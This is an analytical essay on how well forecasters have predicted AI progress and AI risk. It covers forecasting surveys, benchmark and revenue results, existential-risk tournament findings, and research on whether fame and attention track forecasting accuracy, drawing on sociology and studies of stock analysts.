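At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast the coming year. It recruited its 421 entrants mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, so they were far from a random sample. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The figures in the table are from Epoch AI.

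| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
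| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The medians were close on most of the benchmarks. Many entrants guessed too low on Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, which might make their models look dangerous. The revenue forecast was far too low, and the outdated starting figure that misled Cotra explains only part of this. Many entrants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

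The entrants also underestimated one of the dangers they worried about. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for its models helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. They judged their own uncertainty reasonably well, though. Just over a third of them gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average across the seven questions in the table, 77% of those ranges contained it, although only 58% did for the revenue question.

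People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time if there were no real difference. Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about timelines. Eli Lifland expected human-level AI in about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects it to take several decades. They differ largely over what a high benchmark score means for the rest of the economy, and a year of benchmark results can't settle that.

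The AI Futures Project helped design a second survey, which it announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. There are no full results yet because many of the answers depend on where things stand at the end of December.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of 18 months of AI progress by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. His own forecasts came from an article he published in March 2025 and a panel he joined that August. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd also used a survey of AI researchers, the scenario in *AI 2027* and company leaders' public statements.

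| Question | What others expected | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) at the end of 2026 | Lower than Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
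| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | No figure for these two alone | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

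Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given six to 18 months to come true. Musk's and Altman's misses in the AI Forecast Ledger were also mostly about dates. Leaders see unreleased models, so they should have an advantage in short-term predictions. But they also have something to sell and choose which predictions to make, so their record is harder to compare with that of a panel that has to answer every question it is asked.

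The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters still put the chance of it happening that year at only 5%.

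Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in every other field seem to fail for AI, though he noted that some experts don't think there is a problem. Good general accuracy can also hide errors in particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

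Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that many of these misses share one cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. People who trusted the new trend beat him repeatedly, but they may have made only one better judgment, that progress would stay fast.

Not all earlier forecasts made the same mistake. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so they showed no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

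Superforecasters have also changed their minds since 2022. In a spring 2026 survey, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On this question, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, despite their reputation for caution.

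### Does near-term accuracy carry over to risk in 2100?

The tournament's participants disagreed much more about the distant future than about benchmarks. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI.

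The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who are worried about AI nor people who aren't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

It is less clear what else the result shows. A score based on 38 questions, many of them related, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations. If a share *R* of the variation in scores reflects real skill, a true correlation *r* between skill and belief will appear on average as

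$$r_{\text{observed}} = r \times \sqrt{R}$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the true correlation and *R* are both 0.3. The correlation measured in the tournament would then average about 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15 is not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the institute would miss this real correlation nearly half the time.

Near-term questions also can't distinguish between forecasters who give the same answers. In the original results, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they were bound to get similar scores on those, whichever side is right about 2100.

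A correlation of zero wouldn't prove that short-term skill is useless over the long term. Suppose the right estimate is 3%. The accurate forecasters all say between 2% and 4%, and the inaccurate ones say anything from 0.1% to 50%, with as many too low as too high. Accuracy would have no correlation with the size of a forecaster's estimate, but readers should still listen to the accurate forecasters. To detect this, the institute would have to compare how widely the estimates vary within each group and eventually learn the right answer.

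A reader could still give the experts extra credit for doing better on AI. Someone who trusted the two groups equally and averaged their medians would put the chance of extinction at 3.5%. If the four AI results count as two bits in the experts' favour, their weight rises to 80% and the estimate becomes

$$0.8 \times 6\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 5\%$$

This calculation generously assumes that a group that is better at predicting test scores is better by the same margin at predicting extinction from any cause. Even so, it changes the estimate by less than half.

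Other track records are weak evidence for the same conclusion. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done very well in recent contests on general questions and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities.

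Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the tournament participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will show they were wrong. A more charitable explanation is that these participants may share Yudkowsky's view that AI will seem fairly normal until it is able to take over, which implies ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. But this doesn't explain why they also overestimated how high other people's risk estimates were, which Karger and colleagues count as support for their own explanation.

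### What the 2030 questions can add

The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will gain log₂(9), or about 3.2 bits, over the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain 0.12 bits over the experts. Other questions cover spending on computing research, the software industry's share of the American economy and how many people in rich countries have or want jobs. These are closer than mathematics test scores to what people fear or hope AI will do.

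The institute also plans to check whether the people who were accurate by 2024 are accurate again in 2030 and 2050. This would test directly whether skill lasts, which comparing accuracy with beliefs can't do. Open Philanthropy found no sign that Metaculus forecasts about AI were worse when made two years ahead than when made less than a year ahead. Skill might therefore fade slowly, but nobody has measured it over a period close to 78 years.

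Even very informative results may not bring the two sides together. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For a sceptic to reach 20%, the evidence would have to be this many times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't:

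$$\frac{0.20 / 0.80}{0.0012 / 0.9988} \approx 208$$

That is 7.7 bits, whereas the Olympiad gold medal provided one bit of evidence between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. A failed attempt by an AI to seize power might provide 7.7 bits, but it is hard to think of a benchmark score that would.

### The case for judging arguments instead of people

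Some people conclude that readers should examine forecasters' reasons rather than ask who has been right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it hasn't arrived. They also note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. An outsider who just picks one of them to follow won't learn why the others disagree.

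Yudkowsky has been scathing about people who compare forecasts without giving reasons. In the December 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy, he complained about people "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs", and said they had since moved on to made-up probabilities of doom. He objects partly because people can use a date to show which camp they belong to without giving others anything to check. He would rather they argued about why an AI would or wouldn't be dangerous.

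The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more systematic case in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never wiped out a species that built it. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as physicists sometimes can, but there is no such theory of AI takeover. The third is personal judgment, and they argued that nobody can measure how good a forecaster's judgment is about events that are unique or extremely rare.

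The log score shows how serious this last problem is. Suppose some kind of disaster has a 0.01% chance of happening each time, and a forecaster always gives it 1%. She is exaggerating a hundredfold, but compared with a perfect forecaster she loses on average only

$$0.9999 \log_2 \frac{0.9999}{0.99} + 0.0001 \log_2 \frac{0.0001}{0.01} \approx 0.014 \text{ bits}$$

per question. She would have to answer about 70 independent questions of this kind to fall one bit behind. Nobody has answered 70 resolved questions about human extinction.

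Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

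Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Sarma and colleagues reached a similar position by comparing AI with a war over Taiwan. Military planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether it is plausible, how much damage it would do and whether they are ready.

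Another advantage of judging arguments is that a critic doesn't need a forecasting record to find a flaw. Nostalgebraist, for example, objected that Cotra had neglected the most important part of her model.

This approach works well for inexpensive policies that help in many situations, but not all policies are like that. A government considering a long halt to AI development must weigh a certain and very large loss against a risk that may be 0.12% or 20%. Whatever it decides will imply an estimate of that risk, even if it refuses to write one down.

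### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) why it is so hard for outsiders to judge experts' arguments. When two experts disagree, a novice can check some of what they say, which Goldman called *exoteric*. But the important steps are usually *esoteric*, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. She therefore can't follow advice to ignore the experts' reputations and weigh their arguments.

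A non-expert can notice who answers objections and who avoids them. Goldman thought this could give her some indirect evidence about whom to trust, but he warned that a quick, confident reply may only show skill at debating. Yudkowsky and Hanson have been answering each other since 2008, and readers who know the subject well still disagree about who won.

The tournament suggests that even informed people find this hard. Its participants had four months and a financial reason to persuade one another, but neither side changed the other's views much. The format may be partly responsible. Participants recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast, waiting more than a week for a reply and hardly getting to know their mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Better conversations might have changed more minds, but most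 of the public will never put in this much effort.

Goldman listed four other kinds of evidence that a novice can use: how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, what interests and biases the experts have, and how often they have been right before. All four are about people, and each has problems when applied to AI risk.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they would have followed a leader whatever the leader said, as Garfinkel feared of Yudkowsky's admirers. Its value also depends on who counts as an expert. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement were already unusually worried about AI. A survey of machine learning specialists might be biased in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025)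 found that many skilled AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. If the first explanation is right, a novice should listen more to safety specialists, but the second gives her no reason to.

Financial interests don't clearly separate the two sides either. AI companies need customers to consider their products safe, while safety organisations depend on donors who consider AI dangerous. Some company leaders also warn about extinction. They may be sincere, or they may be advertising how powerful their products are.

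Goldman considered past records especially promising because a claim that novices can't check when it is made ("esoteric") can later become one they can ("exoteric"). A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but she can look up on the day. Nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of human extinction, but people can check many of the predicted steps towards it. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether AI can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, and whether it automates more than half of AI research. A novice can ask each expert what they expect on points like these and which answers would change their estimate of the risk. She can then judge the experts by their records on those steps, rather than trusting them because they succeeded at some other kind of forecasting.

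Suppose one sceptic put the risk at 0.1% in 2022 because he thought AI would need many decades to match people at difficult mathematics. AI's Olympiad medals have removed his main reason, and the novice can see that without following any proofs. Another sceptic also said 0.1%, but because she expected companies to notice and correct dangerous behaviour in time. The medals have almost no bearing on her estimate, and the novice should ask her what she would count as companies failing to do so.

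## Whether attention follows accuracy

Goldman's novice can only compare experts she has heard of. By the time she looks up anyone's record, journalists, podcast hosts and funders have usually picked out a few people. Fame is a useful shortcut if they tend to pick accurate forecasters, but otherwise she may carefully compare a few famous people and never hear of the many others who did better.

### What sociologists would expect after a famous hit

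The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "Matthew effect" in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He relied heavily on interviews with American Nobel laureates that Harriet Zuckerman had conducted in the early 1960s. The laureates told her that famous scientists get too much credit when they write a paper with someone unknown, or when someone unknown makes the same discovery independently. One physicist said that before he was well known, it irritated him to see a famous man praised for something he had also worked out. Now, he said, he was probably getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton found the laureates believable because they were describing an injustice that benefited them.

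Merton also cited a study that scored how visible physicists were to their colleagues. Nobel laureates scored 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38 and physicists without awards 17. This is weak evidence, since the laureates had presumably done better work. An anecdote about the physicist Lord Rayleigh is more convincing. A committee of the British Association rejected one of his papers when his name was missing, then found merit in the same paper after learning who had written it, so the paper's quality can't explain the change. But Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors behaved like this.

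If forecasting works the same way, people will be more likely to read a new prediction from a forecaster with a famous hit than an equally good one from an unknown forecaster. They will also credit the famous forecaster with other people's ideas. Later misses should do little damage, because scientists who have become eminent seldom fall far below that level afterwards, which Merton called a "ratchet effect".

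The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise* how outsiders can judge experts. Of credentials, track records and experience, Collins and Evans put the most weight on experience in the relevant field. Outsiders also judge experts, like anyone else, by whether they seem honest and consistent. Fluency is a poor guide to who can do the work. Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of these physicists gave written answers to the same questions. Nine physicists in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were his, and two thought he was the physicist.

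Collins's fluency reflected real knowledge of gravitational waves. But if specialists can't tell a fluent speaker from a practitioner, a podcast host is unlikely to. On this account, a correct prediction about chatbots will also make a forecaster sound like an expert on chip factories, elections and AI takeover, although experience with one subject may help little with the others.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk had formed one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. An accurate prediction by one of them should therefore spread quickly among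 people who share the forecaster's assumptions, and may reach officials as the view of a whole field.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), citing Ahmed and colleagues, says that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual ecosystem.

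True ideas can spread through friends and forums as easily as false ones, so none of this shows that the community's forecasts are wrong. The community also does some of its own checking. Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's misses and the line-by-line grading of Kokotajlo's essay both appeared on its forums. It is harder to tell whether the people who repeat a famous prediction also read the grading.

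### How a hit outlives its evidence

When 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, it first played the audio of its own video about the scenario. The narrator says he is "known for being very early and very right" about AI, and lists four successes from 2021: chatbots, training runs costing $100 million, export controls on chips and chain-of-thought reasoning. All four are fair examples, though Kokotajlo expected the export controls and useful chain of thought later than they came, and the list leaves out his error about propaganda. Nobody would expect a short introduction to include these details, but omitting them makes his record sound better than it was.

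The interviewer added that Kokotajlo had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. His refusal is good evidence that he is sincere, but a listener can easily mistake it for evidence that he is right.

A successful prediction usually starts out as a claim that people can check. Later, it is used to introduce the forecaster, which gives the next host or reporter a reason to invite them. The interviews then help the next forecast reach readers. The 80,000 Hours video includes a clip of Vice President JD Vance telling a journalist who had interviewed Kokotajlo that he had read the paper "of the guy that you had on". Vance identified the author by the interview.

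The people who pass on the success can also look like independent witnesses. In an earlier example, a reader thought there was a 10% chance that a forecaster was skilled, and one surprising hit raised this to 40%. Suppose a podcast host, a journalist and a funder then all praise the forecaster because of that hit. They have no other information, so the reader should stay at 40%. If she treats each of them as a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds, she gets

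$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \approx 5.3$$

which is a probability of 84%.

The mistake also makes her slow to change her mind. If she learns that the hit came with nine misses, she should lower her estimate to 4%. But if she still counts the three endorsements, which relied on that hit, she will only lower it to about 25%. This is Garfinkel's worry about cascades. A cascade can happen without anyone being dishonest or even careless, since each endorser may have made a reasonable judgment from the one hit.

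### What happens to stock analysts

Nobody has long, complete records for AI forecasters, but researchers have them for brokerage analysts who forecast company earnings. These analysts make many forecasts that can be checked within months, and researchers can trace their careers through public data.

*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) studied the forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Some companies are harder to forecast than others, so Hong and Kubik ranked each analyst against the others who covered the same company, and averaged the results over three years. They checked who moved to or from the ten most prestigious houses, such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch. The table compares each group's chance of moving with that of other analysts. The figures for optimism are adjusted for accuracy.

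| Analyst's record | Moving up to a top house | Moving down from one |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate 10% | 41% more likely | 32% less likely, but uncertain |
| Least accurate 10% | 52% less likely | 62% more likely |
| Most optimistic 10% | 90% more likely | 38% less likely |

Accuracy helped brokerage analysts' careers, but the effect was modest in absolute terms. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts moved up in a given year. Accuracy raised that rate by 41%, to 3.8%, while optimism raised it to 5.2%. Optimistic analysts helped their employers sell shares and win business from the companies the analysts covered. AI forecasters have different employers and donors, who may prefer other kinds of error. Yudkowsky, for example, suspected that forecasters told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear.

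Hong and Kubik also tested the effect of something close to a memorable hit, each analyst's best result on a single company, while accounting for average accuracy. One outstanding result slightly raised the chance of moving to a top brokerage house and made little difference to the chance of leaving one. They suggested that such a result may help an analyst get noticed.

Star status gave analysts more protection. Each year, the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers to vote for the best analysts in each industry and calls the winners All-Americans. Poor accuracy clearly made a move down more likely for other analysts, but Hong and Kubik's estimates show no such penalty for All-Americans. Their list included only about 60 All-Americans each year, so the estimate is rough, but it fits Merton's ratchet. Most of the penalty for poor accuracy also disappeared after 1995, during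 the dot-com boom, though this estimate is uncertain too. If the same happens in the AI boom, a forecaster's job would now be poor evidence of accuracy.

Boldness seems to be riskier for beginners. Hong and Kubik cite an earlier study in which young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after bold or inaccurate forecasts. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1998) found that older analysts published forecasts earlier than younger ones and strayed further from the consensus. If AI forecasting works like this, the public will hear bold predictions mostly from people who are already famous or who had little to lose, and beginners with unusual views will keep quiet.

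### Are the stars better?

Studies of star analysts seem to contradict one another. Fang and Yasuda (2004), in *Analyst Reputation, Underwriting Pressure, and Forecast Accuracy*, found that the stars, known as All-Americans, were significantly more accurate than other analysts between 1983 and 2002. Analysts at the largest banks became less accurate when many companies were going public and the banks had most to gain from optimism, but All-Americans did not. Their fame may have made them more careful by giving them more to lose.

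Xi Li and Douglas Emery studied 5,941 analysts from 1993 to 2005 and concluded that the rankings in *Institutional Investor* and the *Wall Street Journal* were essentially popularity contests, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2013). In the year after analysts joined the *Journal*'s list, they gave worse investment recommendations than analysts who weren't on it. That may partly be because luck had helped them make the list, since the *Journal* says it chooses analysts by their recent performance.

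A third study, of more than 13,000 analysts from 1984 to 2002, helps explain the disagreement. Its lead researcher told the Illinois News Bureau that the differences between stars and other analysts were disappointingly small and that stardom was perhaps "more of a publicity game". With thousands of analysts, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter to an investor.

Accuracy may also matter more for becoming famous than for staying famous. *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings* (Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere, 2016) examined 15 years of European rankings. Analysts needed to make good recommendations to enter the *Institutional Investor* list, but the quality of their recommendations was irrelevant to whether they stayed on it or reached the top. The size of the analyst's employer mattered most for recognition.

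Pay follows a similar pattern. *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) used pay records from one major bank. Analysts with star status earned more, but there was no evidence that those with more accurate earnings forecasts did. Accuracy was related to whether analysts left the bank, apparently because they had to be reasonably accurate to keep their jobs.

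*Investor Reaction to Celebrity Analysts* (Bonner, Hugon and Walther, 2007) is the closest study to the question about AI forecasters. It measured stock analysts' fame by how often the media mentioned them. When an analyst changed a forecast, share prices moved more if the analyst was famous, even after allowing for accuracy and awards. One of the researchers told Kellogg Insight (*Celebrity Analyst Influence on the Stock Market*, 2007) that there was no compelling evidence that the famous analysts were more accurate. Prices partly reversed when companies announced their actual earnings, so Bonner and colleagues concluded that investors had overreacted.

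The biggest difference between stock analysts and AI forecasters is how soon people learn that they misjudged one. Investors who trust a famous analyst too much find out at the next earnings report. A government that trusts a famous forecaster of AI risk too much, or too little, may not find out for decades. Employers in finance could also look up every analyst's average accuracy, and they still paid some attention to a single outstanding result. In AI, where people rarely have an average to look up, one correct prediction probably counts for more.

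### What is known about attention to AI forecasters

According to 80,000 Hours, roughly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and videos about the scenario have had millions of views. Visitors may have read little of the scenario or disagreed with it, but few forecasts on any subject reach that many people or a vice president. The attention came before anyone could check the scenario's accuracy, so it can't have been a response to that. The accuracy of the 2021 essay could have contributed, but the quality of the story, Alexander's fame and the subject itself must have contributed too.

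The people who do best in open surveys can go unnamed. Epoch AI's report on the 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 gives the names and ranks of only two, Cotra (third) and Peter Wildeford (14th). Both were already well known, and the top two finishers aren't named. Epoch AI mentioned Cotra and Wildeford as examples of entrants with serious credentials, and other entrants may not have wanted publicity. Still, readers can't use the report to find other accurate forecasters to follow.

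It is tempting to conclude from these two that famous forecasters are accurate. If ranks were random, the chance that two particular entrants would both finish in the top 14 is

$$\frac{14}{421} \times \frac{13}{420} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. But the report may have mentioned these two partly because they did well. If 20 well-known people entered, the chance that at least two of them would finish in the top 14 by luck is about 14%. To tell the difference, a reader would need to know how all the well-known entrants did.

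Wildeford's other results are better evidence. He came first out of 2,975 in a forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and the website Metaculus. *Open Thread 419*, which announced the result, calls him a "forecasting celebrity" and says he regularly finishes in about the top 20. If every entrant had equal skill, the chance of finishing in the top 20 of a contest this size would be 0.7%, and the chance of doing so twice would be about one in 22,000. Even among 2,975 people, luck would rarely give anyone two such finishes, let alone more. So fame and accuracy sometimes go together, at least for someone who keeps entering contests.

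Attention followed accuracy less clearly in Cotra's case. She became widely known for her 2020 report, whose median date now looks much too late, and her third place came five years later. If attention strictly followed accuracy, hers would have begun in 2026. On the *AI 2027* team, Lifland had the best record on scored forecasts, but the public knows Kokotajlo better. These are only a few cases, and others could support the opposite conclusion. Tetlock found that the political experts most in demand were more overconfident than obscure ones, but nobody seems to have checked whether this holds for AI forecasters.

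### How to find out

Nobody seems to have published a study that correlates the attention AI forecasters receive with their accuracy scores. Such a study would not be especially difficult, because press mentions, podcast appearances, forum votes and grants are mostly public, and several contests have scored hundreds of people on the same questions.

A researcher could start with everyone who entered the AI Digest's 2025 and 2026 surveys and agrees to take part, whether or not they did well. For each person she would count mentions in the press and on podcasts during the year before the survey's results came out and the year after. Forum votes and grants deserve separate counts, because they come from a much smaller group of people. Accuracy would be the person's average log score compared with the median forecast on the same questions. She could then estimate

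$$\log(1 + A_{\text{after}}) = a + b \log(1 + A_{\text{before}}) + cS + dH + \text{controls}$$

where *A* is the number of mentions, *S* is the average score and *H* is the score on the person's single best prediction. If attention follows accuracy, *c* should be positive. If it follows salient hits, *d* should be positive even among people with the same average. A value of *b* close to 1 would mean that fame mostly perpetuates itself.

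She would need to control for at least three things:

- **Writing skill.** Clear writers may attract readers and also think more clearly. Volunteers could rate short passages without knowing who wrote them.
- **Institutional post.** Someone at OpenAI gets more calls from reporters and also sees better information.
- **Topic.** A forecast about human extinction gets more coverage than one about test scores, regardless of who makes it.

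A correlation between attention and accuracy could also mean that attention causes accuracy, since fame can give people access to better information, as Denrell's argument about second successes suggests. Measuring attention before and after the results helps show which came first. Contests that publish a top-ten list would help even more. The people in tenth and eleventh place have almost the same skill, so if those in tenth place reliably get more attention afterwards, the list must be causing it. This would take many contests, since each one provides only one such pair.

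The 2025 survey alone is large enough for a preliminary test. With 421 people, the study would usually detect a measured correlation of about 0.14. But if only 30% of the variation in one year's scores reflects real skill, the true correlation between skill and attention would have to be about 0.25 to produce a measured correlation that large. This calculation is somewhat optimistic, because most entrants probably get no press coverage.

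The worst problem is that many prominent forecasters don't enter public contests. Yudkowsky has no comparable set of scores, and neither do most chief executives of AI companies. People with large reputations have little to gain from a contest and can lose a lot, so the study would miss many of the people it is meant to cover. Funders and journalists could reduce this problem by asking prominent forecasters to answer a standard set of questions before giving them money or airtime, but so far they don't seem to do this.

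An experiment based on the Rayleigh anecdote would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could show editors or grantmakers the same forecast with one of three introductions. The first would leave out the forecaster's name, the second would mention a famous correct prediction, and the third would give the forecaster's complete record, including that prediction and several wrong ones. If the famous prediction alone raises readers' confidence much more than the complete record does, they are responding to the introduction, since the forecast is the same.

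### What attention may properly reward

Even if the study found no correlation, that wouldn't prove that people are paying attention to the wrong forecasters. Merton thought the Matthew effect was unfair to individuals but could be useful to science, because no one can read everything and a famous name on a paper could keep a good idea from being ignored. In the 1960s, about half of the research reports in psychology's core journals reached 1% of psychologists or fewer, and readers chose 15% to 23% of their articles because of who wrote them.

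Merton's example was Sigmund Freud. Many of Freud's ideas had also occurred to other people, but the ideas were scattered, and psychologists didn't notice them together until one prominent person presented them. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay similarly brought together the views of people inside AI companies and got them noticed, and it deserved attention for that even if his forecasts were no better than theirs.

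Accuracy can also be a poor measure of how much a forecaster contributes. UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts’ earnings forecasts* describes research on analysts who rely less on company managers' guidance. Their forecasts become less accurate, because managers know a lot about their own companies. But the forecasts of analysts with good reputations become more informative, because they contain information investors hadn't already heard from managers. This supports Ngo's point that someone who copies the consensus will look accurate but contribute very little.

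A forecaster who warns of neglected dangers, giving each a 10% chance, will look wrong about nine times out of ten even if her probabilities are exactly right. A society that listened only to people whose predicted events usually happened would hear about such dangers too late.

These are good reasons to read a famous forecaster, but they don't justify moving far towards the forecaster's numbers. The investors whom Bonner and colleagues studied went wrong by moving prices too far in response to celebrity analysts, not by reading them first. In practice, though, people who hear from someone a hundred times usually come to believe some of what that person says. Attention to new ideas is also useful only if it shifts to the next person who has one, and the European rankings suggest that it often doesn't.

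### Can AI forecasters show which predictions were hard?

A reader who hears of a famous correct prediction wants to know how surprising it was at the time. Until recently, finding out meant asking people afterwards, when hindsight had affected their judgment, or paying experts to forecast in advance. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems can now make these forecasts in minutes.

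ForecastBench is a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy in July 2026. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often involve unusual events. In early results, 17 AI entries were ahead on questions generated from economic and other data. The comparison is imperfect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

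To use such a system as a standard of difficulty, someone would ask it for a probability on the day a prediction comes out. If the AI gives an event probability *p* and the event happens, the most that any human forecaster could have gained on the AI, by being completely certain, is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. For an event that the AI considered 60% likely, this is 0.7 bits. For one that it considered 2% likely, it is 5.6 bits. A pundit who celebrates a correct prediction of the first kind is celebrating very little.

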